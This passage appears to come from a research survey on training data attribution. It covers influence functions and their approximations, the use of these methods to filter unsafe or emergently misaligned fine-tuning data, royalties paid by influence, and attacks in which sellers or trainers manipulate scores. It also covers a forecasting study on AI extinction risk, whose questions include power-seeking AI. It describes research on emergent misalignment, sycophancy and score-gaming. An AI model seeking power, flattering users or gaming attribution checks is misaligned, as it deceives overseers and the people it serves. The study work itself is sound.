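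Neural networks also break the assumptions behind the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula requires a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but developers usually stop training before reaching one, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Researchers add a small constant to the curvature to make the inverse exist, but the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example. Dai and colleagues interpret the result as the trained model's response to a little more weight on the example. Even an exact leave-one-out value would be an unstable target, because training runs vary randomly.

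### What the approximations give up

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns, and the gradient for each training example has a billion entries. Several shortcuts make it feasible to compute influence functions at this scale.

The crudest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction and leaves the dot product of two gradients. Researchers often divide by the gradients' lengths so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate.

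EK-FAC approximates the curvature by ignoring interactions between layers and describing each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals that training sends back through it. This assumes that the inputs are unrelated to the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, but EK-FAC only needs to invert the two small matrices separately, and each has a million entries. An extra pass over the data corrects the scale of the curvature in different directions.

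TRAK instead shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which applies attribution to image generators, notes that the developer can store the short gradients and reuse them instead of recomputing the gradients of the whole training set for each new question. LoGra shortens a layer's inputs and error signals separately, so it never has to form the full gradient. With 64 numbers for each, the layer above needs 4,096 numbers per example instead of a million. Both methods lose more detail as the lists get shorter.

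Path-based methods drop the assumption that training reached a minimum. Like Wang and colleagues' leave-one-out estimate for Pythia-410M, they follow the effect of omitting an example from one step, $t^*$, through the rest of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the estimate for plain SGD as

$$\eta_{t^*}\,q^{T}\Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]g_{z},$$

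where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ the curvature at step $t$. Leaving out the example changes the parameters by $\eta_{t^*}g_z$, and each later step multiplies the difference by $I-\eta_tH_t$. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, ten later steps reduce the difference to 35% of its original size. The price of path-based methods is that the developer must record the run or replay it, and small errors accumulate along the way.

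### How close the estimates come

The computing problem is now much smaller. The software library in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran gradient comparison, K-FAC (EK-FAC without the extra correction) and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. These were speed tests on 512 short texts, so they don't show how accurate the scores were at that size.

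To test accuracy, they trained GPT-2 small on 512 passages of text. They then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The best path-based estimate had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes, where 1 means exactly the same order. Another path-based method, MAGIC, reached 0.833 but took longer.

These figures are high, but the training run had only 16 steps. Deng and colleagues found that the estimates get worse as the path gets longer and the step size grows. They trace the error to formulas that don't match the training procedure, the use of slopes in place of the true curved response, and, to a small extent, rounding and other hardware effects. The largest mismatch between formula and training procedure is that existing formulas assumed SGD, while developers mostly use AdamW, a version of Adam.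 Ding and colleagues corrected this mismatch for In-Run Data Shapley.

Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. For GPT-2 at the lowest step size they tried, the AdamW version raised the correlation with retraining from 0.480 to 0.842. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters fine-tuned to follow instructions, it raised the correlation from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest step size but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at the highest. The accuracy of an attribution therefore depends on training settings that the developer chose for other reasons.

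Different kinds of attribution methods also disagree about which training data is influential. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used gradients, some the model's internal activations, some a separate text-embedding model (which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning), and some only the words that texts share. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when shared-word methods were paired with text-embedding methods.

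Even within the gradient family, their results showed that rankings made with and without the curvature correction had almost no correlation on average. Yet each method's results could be predicted well from the other's. The prediction test counts a consistently reversed order as a success, so the correction may have reversed the ranking for some queries. A developer who deletes the data at the top of such a list could be deleting data that belongs at the bottom.

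### Looking for a known cause

Methods can agree and still all be wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew which training sentences had taught the model something. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained the property. If only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the sentences withheld from the second.

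The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which is correct in "I'm not playing anymore" but incorrect in "I'm playing anymore". With the largest corpus, the full model chose the correct sentence 86% of the time, while the model trained without the relevant sentences did so 54% of the time. To find the source of such a preference, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.

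Of the ten sentences the influence methods ranked highest, up to 86% had the target property for sentences like "there are few cars", 51% for "anymore" and similar words, 30% for reflexives like "himself", and 35% for facts. BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words, found reflexives perfectly because the sentence pairs differed in exactly those words. It matched the best influence method on one other grammatical pattern and did worse on the remaining two and on facts. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar, and plain gradient comparison was the weakest throughout.

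In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the top-ranked sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23", which ranked highly because dividing by the gradient's length favours very short texts.

Not all of these are mistakes. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee contains no reflexive, but it may still help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". To test this kind of indirect evidence, Dai and colleagues took 15 grammatical patterns and, for each, found the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus. They removed these sentences, trained a new model from scratch and compared it with one trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

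Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for every pattern and in all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less. These results are the best evidence here that influence functions identify groups of examples that matter, including examples a person would not have picked. They do not confirm the size of any single score, and the largest losses were mostly for patterns the models had barely learned.

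The check took 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, even though the models had only 67 million parameters. Dai and colleagues lacked the resources to run it on larger ones. Scores can now be computed for very large models, but retraining tests remain impractical for them, so developers will often have to act on scores that nobody has checked at that scale.

### Finding unsafe examples

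For safety, the practical alternative to an attribution method is a program that simply reads the training data. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They gave each method 10 to 30 other unsafe examples and had it rank the training data by influence on those examples. A harder version also included safe refusals of harmful requests in the training data, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style.

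The table shows results averaged over three sources of unsafe examples, with Llama-3.2-1B as the trained model. The score measures how well a ranking puts unsafe examples first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score below 0.01.

| Method | What it uses | Ordinary conversations only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Classifier trained to detect unsafe text | 0.827 | 0.817 |
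| Llama Guard 3 | Classifier trained to detect unsafe text | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Rep-Sim | Similarity of the model's internal activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | Gradients adjusted for the optimiser | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | Gradients and curvature | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Classifier trained to detect unsafe text | 0.269 | 0.253 |

The two best classifiers beat every influence method, and adding refusals barely reduced their performance. Influence methods flagged many of the refusals as unsafe, and deleting those would remove examples that teach a model to refuse. Activation similarity, which doesn't estimate influence, also beat the influence methods. But not every classifier did well, and influence methods ranked the examples from JailbreakBench, a highly structured set of harmful requests, almost perfectly when the data contained no refusals.

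Text similarity can be a reasonable compromise. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, ran the harder version for one source of unsafe examples, with a different model. Matching by shared words scored 0.292, an ordinary text-embedding model 0.544 and LESS 0.659. LESS took 80 minutes and the embedding model two. Training the embedding model to imitate gradient-based rankings took four more minutes and raised its score to 0.646. The trained model performs much worse on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, so it may be least reliable for a new kind of unsafe example.

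Finding the hidden examples is useful only if removing them changes the model. Jiao and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the worst category of unsafe answer after training with and without them. The rate was 86% with them and 62% without for one source, and 60% and 56% for JailbreakBench. Even a perfect filter could only have reduced the rates to 62% and 56%, because most of the unsafe behaviour didn't depend on the hidden examples.

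### Removing the examples and training again

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suits retraining tests because the experimenter knows which data is bad.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching for training texts that influenced one answer often finds texts with similar wording, when the developer cares about a broader trait, such as "evil". The method replaces the answer with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents the trait. The gradient $q$ then measures how the parameters affect the strength of that trait, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

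The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad examples were misaligned opinions in one dataset, and bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions in the others. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had another AI model rate how evil its answers were. Removing these examples substantially lowered the rating in every case, and training on only the highest-scoring examples raised it. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the conclusions largely held for a second model and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

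Kowal and colleagues simplified their formula to get a score that takes much less compute and was often about as good as ordinary influence functions. If we replace the curvature with the identity and ignore how different inputs share parameters, the formula reduces to the overlap between $v$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. We can approximate that gradient by the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would have given. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score, $v\cdot a$, where $a$ is the activations for the training example.

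Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. But the simple score is also high for examples that only repeat what the model would output anyway, and training on those changes the model little. Both methods need someone to define the trait first.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a broader test in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They began with emergent misalignment, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove, and they trained again on the remaining 6,000.

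| Method of choosing what to remove | Removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI model that reads each example | 97% | 0.0% |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC picked improved behaviour barely more than removing examples at random. The method based on changes in activations removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left only half as many misaligned answers, so some risky examples must have mattered much more than others. An AI model that read the examples solved the problem completely, but it took the most compute once the team scored several behaviours, because EK-FAC can reuse its curvature estimate for each one.

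The team then studied behaviours that a model picks up in ordinary fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores for each behaviour, and trained again. Whichever method they used, removing the top-ranked examples was no better than removing random ones for most behaviours, with refusing requests the main exception.

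Training only on coding problems also brought out many of the behaviours. Even removing all bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use bold in fewer answers. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had learned these behaviours at an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out by moving the model into the role of an assistant. This was a short project with a reduced version of fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for a full-scale run.

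The finding resembles the problem of the two identical test reports, except that thousands of examples can each bring out the same behaviour. Removing the top quarter still leaves plenty of substitutes. A low influence score can therefore mean either that an example is harmless or that it is one of many harmful examples with the same effect.

Filtering training data by content before a model learns from it may work better for dangerous knowledge. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered information about biological threats out of the pretraining data. When they fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, the filtered models improved but still scored noticeably lower on a test of that knowledge than the unfiltered baseline.

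*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text were less toxic but harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. This problem did not appear in the paper's own experiments, which filtered out knowledge of unwanted subjects token by token, and the filtered models learned to refuse better than an unfiltered one. However, the paper warns that a capable model might learn from a few examples that the filter missed.

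### Rewriting instead of deleting

An influential example may be worth changing even if deleting it has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most strengthened or weakened a behaviour. They then compared deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and keeping the question but replacing the answer.

Their main test was whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer. They changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers moved the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

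They repeated the experiment for safety refusals with OLMo2-7B. On one set of harmful prompts designed to get around safeguards, the unmodified model had a safety score of 0.792. Deleting examples lowered the score to between 0.763 and 0.784, whether they were the most helpful, the most harmful or chosen at random. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880, while rewriting random ones gave 0.795.

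Influence functions also identified examples where bad answers would do a lot of harm, although their advantage over random choice varied. When Luo and colleagues rewrote answers in the most helpful examples to comply with harmful requests, the score on the same prompts fell to 0.334, compared with 0.346 when they rewrote random examples. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 for the most helpful examples and to 0.631 for random ones.

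The model with stronger refusals also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures this problem, changing the most helpful examples to refusals lowered the score from 0.516 to 0.252, while changing random ones lowered it only to 0.504. Luo and colleagues suspect that their examples of the target behaviour were too broad, and they don't consider the method ready for safety refusals.

In the experiments on unanswerable questions, the team also tried a simpler way of selecting examples, choosing those whose activations pointed most strongly in a direction associated with unanswerability. Rewriting these examples to discourage the model from declining to answer worked about as well as rewriting examples chosen by influence, but rewriting them to encourage declining worked much less well, probably because many of them already contained refusals.

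### Data that does not exist yet

Influence functions can score a new example without training on it. The developer computes the example's gradient on the current model and uses it to estimate the effect of adding the example. Suppose the model is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. The estimated effect of adding a 10 is an increase of 8/3, or about 2.67, but the true increase is 2. For two 10s, the estimates add up to 5.33, but the mean rises by only 3.2 because the second 10 adds just 1.2, a diminishing return that adding up the scores leaves out.

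One remedy is to recompute the scores as training goes on. Deng and colleagues found that choosing data during training, looking only a few steps ahead, often worked at least as well as choosing it all in advance. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions and dropped the half of each batch that was least useful for summarising conversations. The model's perplexity (a measure of error) on that task was 5.11, compared with 6.31 when it trained on everything.

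Simple methods are again hard to beat for choosing general pretraining text. In Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, a billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on seven tests after training on randomly chosen text. It averaged 50.3% when the text was chosen by comparing gradients, which took 11 times as much computing in total. With text chosen by a classifier that rated how educational each text was, the model averaged 50.6% and needed only 7% more computing than with random choice.

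All of these methods need the text of a candidate example to compute its gradient, so they cannot score examples that nobody has written yet. The rewriting experiments come closest to guiding the collection of new data. They identified existing questions for which a new answer would change the model a great deal, and a developer could use such a list to decide which answers to commission from experts. A developer could also collect more data with the features that influential examples share, but only a retraining test on the new data would confirm that it helped.

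The formula also needs $q$, which requires examples or a description of the behaviour being traced. A developer can search for the causes of deception only after deciding what deception looks like in the model's answers or activations. Developers can't use the formula to trace a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, because they have nothing to compute a gradient from.

Influence functions do not measure the value of safety tests. If a laboratory tests a finished model for dangerous capabilities and nobody trains on the results, the model's parameters stay the same. The results therefore have no influence score, even if the developer decides not to release the model because of them.

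## Paying authors by influence, and how both sides can game it

Influence scores can also determine who gets paid. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for AI-generated music. The idea comes from YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted songs in uploaded videos and directs the videos' revenue to the songs' owners. A generated song contains no recording to match, so the platform would instead estimate how much less likely the model would have been to produce the song without each piece of training music. It would then pay the owners of the most influential pieces from the song's earnings.

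In the simplest version, an independent attributor ranks the training examples behind each part of an output and splits the payment equally among the top $k$. Lower-ranked examples get nothing because small scores are the least reliable. If outside authors own $n_j$ of the top $k$ examples at point $j$, their share of each dollar over $T$ points is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{n_j}{k}.$$

With $k=4$, if authors own three of the top four examples at one point and one of the top four at the next, they get (3/4 + 1/4)/2 of a dollar, or 50 cents. The AI company keeps the other 50 cents if it owns the remaining examples or they are out of copyright.

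### How good the scores are, and who uses them

Deng and colleagues computed influence scores with TRAK and LoGra, which both compress gradients to save computation. They then removed random groups of training pieces, retrained the model and compared the results with the scores. For a model fine-tuned on 28,000 excerpts of pop songs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.366 for TRAK and 0.410 for LoGra. Scores based on how similar two pieces sound did far worse, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Influence is therefore a much better basis for royalties than similarity, but a correlation of 0.41 is weak support for paying an individual songwriter, especially because the test removed groups of pieces, while royalties are paid for single ones.

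The payment rule also affects how concentrated the payments are. In a simulation with 500 generated pieces, paying only the top-ranked training piece for each one gave 59.6% of the money to 1% of the training pieces. Splitting the money equally among the top 500 cut that share to 2.6%. Weighting the top 500 by rank, so that second place earns half as much as first and third place a third as much, made it 10.8%.

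Rights societies have started to build attribution into licences. Stim, which represents over 100,000 songwriters and publishers in Sweden, signed its first such licence in September 2025 with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. Another company, Sureel, traces Songfox's output to the works behind it (Desmarais, 2025). Stim divides payments for training equally among all the works in the licence and uses attribution only for payments on generated music. Where attribution is unreliable, it relies instead on how the service used the works in training. Stim calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires licensees to submit monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology.

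In Canada, SOCAN approved the company Musical AI as an attribution partner in July 2026 (SOCAN, 2026). The partnership is still a pilot, and SOCAN will explore whether the technology is accurate and reliable enough to support payments, according to SOCAN Magazine.

Some companies already advertise payment by influence. Soundverse's *AI Music Licensing Rates* describes a programme that calculates rights holders' earnings each time its model generates music. ProRata (2025) offers content owners half of the revenue from AI answers to questions, which it divides by ranking the sources behind each answer. Fortune (2026) reports that Parallel, a start-up, launched a product called Index that aims to pay publishers according to what their pages contribute to an AI agent's work. Measuring a page's contribution may be easier than attributing a song to training data, because the payer can rerun the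 agent without a page it read while working, with no retraining.

### Sellers who make their data look unusual

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a seller could raise its payments by altering its data. In the main experiments, a developer trained an image classifier on 10,000 images and later retrained it on 11,000, of which 100 came from the cheating seller. For each test image, the 100 most influential training images earned equal payments.

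The cheater made small changes to real images and left their labels correct. In one version of the attack, the cheater knew the developer's training method and the kind of data used. In the other, the cheater could only query the existing model for predictions. The table shows the cheater's share of all payments.

| Images and model | Attribution method | Unaltered images | Altered with knowledge of data and training | Altered using the model's predictions |
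|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| Photographs, larger neural network | TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |

Data Shapley was also vulnerable. A seller with 3.5% of the images in another digit dataset raised its share from 1.5% to 4.4%. In a text experiment using TRAK and a small language model, a seller with well under 1% of the data raised its share from 0.35% to 0.92%.

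The second version of the attack works because unusual examples tend to have more influence. An image that is hard for the model to classify has a large gradient, which usually raises its score. The cheater can plan the changes using the old model because replacing a few examples among thousands hardly alters anyone else's score. Wang and colleagues prove this for influence functions under certain smoothness conditions.

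Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the payments for digits. For photographs, they raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, so some of the gain didn't depend on careful design. The attacks were least effective on the photograph model, which was the largest of the image classifiers. It is unclear how well they would work on a modern language model.

Later work suggests that sellers may need even less information. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) considers scores that value an example by how much the model memorises it, and sellers who don't collude or know the exact valuation algorithm. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes an attack in federated learning that changes contributors' relative scores. A few honest contributors kept their scores or gained slightly, so a payer couldn't identify the cheater just by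 looking for whoever gained.

Burnat and Davidson's method of grouping copies to counter false names is unlikely to stop a seller who alters distinct images, because there are no copies to group. *ANML* (2026) proposes considering whether a contributor has passed verification, their track record and how recent their data is. This would make it harder to cheat repeatedly from new accounts, but a seller with a good record could still alter the next batch.

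### A trainer who chooses the winners

Whoever trains the model can change the influence scores without altering the data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a trainer who might collude with one of the sellers. The trainer looks for a model that is about as accurate as an honestly trained one, but in which the seller's examples rank higher by influence.

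Yadav and colleagues trained simple classifiers on three sets of images and tried to move 50 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, to first place in the influence ranking. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the dataset, while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. A more obvious approach, giving the chosen image extra weight in training, never worked within that limit. They also proved that for some examples no logistic regression model gives the desired ranking.

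The attack is possible because many models can make nearly the same predictions while depending on different examples. An auditor who checks only the finished model's accuracy would therefore miss it. Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences, which they did not test. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof of honest training, or an auditor could check that the model's parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. This check would be hard to apply to large language models, which rarely reach a minimum.

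### Learning more from authors and paying them less

An AI company may be able to reduce authors' pay without secretly searching for a suitable model. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that further training can do this even when the attributor is independent, has the real data and examines the model that customers use. In their experiments, the company doesn't know which attribution method the attributor will use and can't query it.

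The experiment used NanoGPT, a small language model, trained on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. Fifteen of the books counted as the work of authors entitled to payment, and the company could use the other five for free. The model continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the attributor split the payment equally among the 1,000 most influential training examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books.

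Before any further training, the authors received $0.72 of each dollar, close to the $0.75 they would get if all 20 books earned the same. The company then fine-tuned the model on the authors' books. In some versions it also made the model unlearn the free books, by adjusting the parameters so that the model predicted them less well.

| Further training | Next-character accuracy on the authors' held-out text | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra |
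|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on the authors' books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning of the free books | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning of the free books | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

The stronger unlearning cut the worst-hit author's share under TRAK from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model on only the script of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. Afterwards, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

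Keating and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the gradients. If the model gives the correct next character a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$ and the error signal for that character has size $1-p$. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5 for both an author's example and a free one, so each signal is 0.5. If fine-tuning raises $p$ to 0.9 on the author's example, its signal shrinks to 0.1. If unlearning lowers $p$ to 0.1 on the free example, its signal grows to 0.9. If nothing else changed, two examples that started with equal scores would then differ by a factor of nine. Sellers in Wang and colleagues' experiments exploited the same property by making their images harder to learn.

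A low score for a well-learned passage may be correct. NanoGPT's training examples are overlapping stretches of 256 characters, so if one is removed, the model can learn almost the same thing from many others. The leave-one-out value of a single example could therefore be tiny, as with the two identical test reports. But this would be a poor reason to pay the author less, since the model would lose a great deal if all the author's text were removed. Retraining the model without an author's whole book would show more directly how much it depends on that book.

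### How much value the company kept

The largest pay cut came with a drop in the model's accuracy on unseen text by the authors, from about two in three characters predicted correctly to fewer than half. Keating and colleagues suspect that the drop after fine-tuning alone came from overfitting, meaning the model learned the training passages too closely and became worse at new ones.

The evidence that the model kept its value is that another AI model, GPT-4o, became better at recognising which book a continuation sounded like. But a text can be easy to recognise because it repeats characters' names or memorised phrases, and GPT-4o didn't rate whether the writing was good or made sense. The model might satisfy a company selling short imitations of famous authors, but probably not one selling a general writing assistant.

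The saving may also be too small to justify making the model worse. Suppose royalties are 10% of revenue. Cutting the authors' share from $0.72 to $0.26 saves the company 4.6% of revenue, and it could easily lose more than that if customers notice the decline in quality. Fine-tuning alone is a more realistic concern because a company might do it anyway, but it saves only 0.7% of revenue under TRAK and 0.5% under LoGra.

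Keating and colleagues argue that a company could defend both steps as normal engineering. This is plausible for fine-tuning, but the company would find it harder to explain to an auditor why it unlearned books that are free to use and that nobody had asked it to remove.

The experiment also used a very small model, which had about 11 million parameters and predicted one character at a time. Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They tested only two attribution methods, and the drop was much smaller under LoGra than under TRAK. The results therefore show that this kind of payment can reward the wrong behaviour, but not how much authors would lose under a commercial licence.

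### Changing the scores or the payment rule

Keating and colleagues leave defences to future work. One possible defence is to divide each gradient by its length, so that an example doesn't earn less just because the model has learned it well. This would remove the factor of nine in the example above. But it could favour very short texts, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, although using equally long texts would reduce that problem. A trainer could still change the direction of the gradients, and nobody has yet tested normalised scores against Keating and colleagues' attacks.

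Another untested option is to compute the scores on a version of the model saved before any fine-tuning or unlearning. Later changes to the parameters couldn't affect the scores of the training data, though they could still affect what the model writes. But the scores would miss whatever the model learned from authors during fine-tuning. The company could also respond by changing the first stage of training, for example by training on the authors' books more often than on the free ones.

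Stim's *License for AI services* also requires a new licence if the company retrains the model or trains it further. This gives Stim a chance to review the change, but the company could do all its fine-tuning before the first release.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) concerns cryptographic proofs that check the attribution itself. These proofs could expose an attributor who reports false scores, but they wouldn't help against Keating and colleagues' method, in which the attributor calculates every score correctly.

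The company has no motive to manipulate scores if payments don't depend on them. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide money based on how much each rights holder contributes to the dataset. Stim's equal payments for training follow a similar principle. In the NanoGPT experiment, an equal payment per book would have given the authors $0.75 whatever the company did afterwards. But equal payments ignore quality and bring back the incentive to split works, because a musician could register one long piece as several short ones.

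A compromise is to fix the total that goes to outside authors and use influence only to divide it among them. ProRata's 50% share for content owners works this way if none of it goes to the company's own material or to free material. The company would then gain nothing by shifting credit to free books. Sellers could still alter their data to take money from one another, and a trainer could still favour a seller who offered a bribe.

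The attributor's independence would matter even more under this rule, because every change in the scores would move money between rights holders. In June 2026, Warner Music Group, one of the largest music rights holders, agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel says it will continue to operate as a standalone platform. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes the attribution technology in Stim's licence as "neutral" and "third-party", but Warner would profit if the scores favoured its own catalogue.

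## Which questions about AI risk are worth answering

Unlike Shapley values and influence functions, value of information is designed for choosing what to measure before anyone has the data. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), used a version of it to compare questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

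### From interviews to a shortlist

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting near-term events. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, which the team defined as AI reducing the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, usually for three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. These answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and gives an updated probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

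The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One expert feared that AI systems would take away many people's control over an important part of their lives. The answer to the resulting question is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or more, stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cause one of several similar harms. The team calls such an event an administrative disempowerment warning shot.

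Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and the team used these ratings to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes rating each shortlisted question. These longer ratings covered 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites, mainly Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts each rated a few questions chosen at random, so every question had between four and six expert ratings. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

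### How the study measures information

Let $U$ stand for extinction and $c$ for a yes to the question. A forecaster states $P(U)$, $P(c)$ and $P(U|c)$. These determine $P(U|\neg c)$, the probability of extinction after a no, because the average of $P(U|c)$ and $P(U|\neg c)$, weighted by the probabilities of a yes and a no, must equal $P(U)$.

The measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probabilities,

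$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the log score that someone who believes $p$ expects to lose by reporting $q$. The study's value of information is the average divergence between the updated belief and the current one:

$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U|\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

This is an expected gain in log score on the extinction question, and it doesn't involve any decision.

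For example, suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 11%, and the event's absence would lower it to 1%. The divergence is 0.1018 nats if the event happens and 0.0031 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1018 + 0.9 × 0.0031 = 0.0130 nats.

The largest possible gain comes from learning whether extinction will happen. It equals the entropy of the current belief, −0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 = 0.0980 nats. Dividing 0.0130 by 0.0980 gives 13%, which McCaslin and colleagues call the percentage of maximum value of information. They use percentages because a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove, so even a very relevant question would get a tiny score in nats.

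The percentage is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, though a particular answer can increase uncertainty. If the event in the example happens, the entropy rises from 0.098 to 0.347 nats, because the forecast moves from 2% to 11%, which is closer to even odds.

### Which questions scored highest

The table shows the average percentage of maximum for some of the questions. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. An aligned system is one that reliably pursues the goals people intend.

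| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk, by 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
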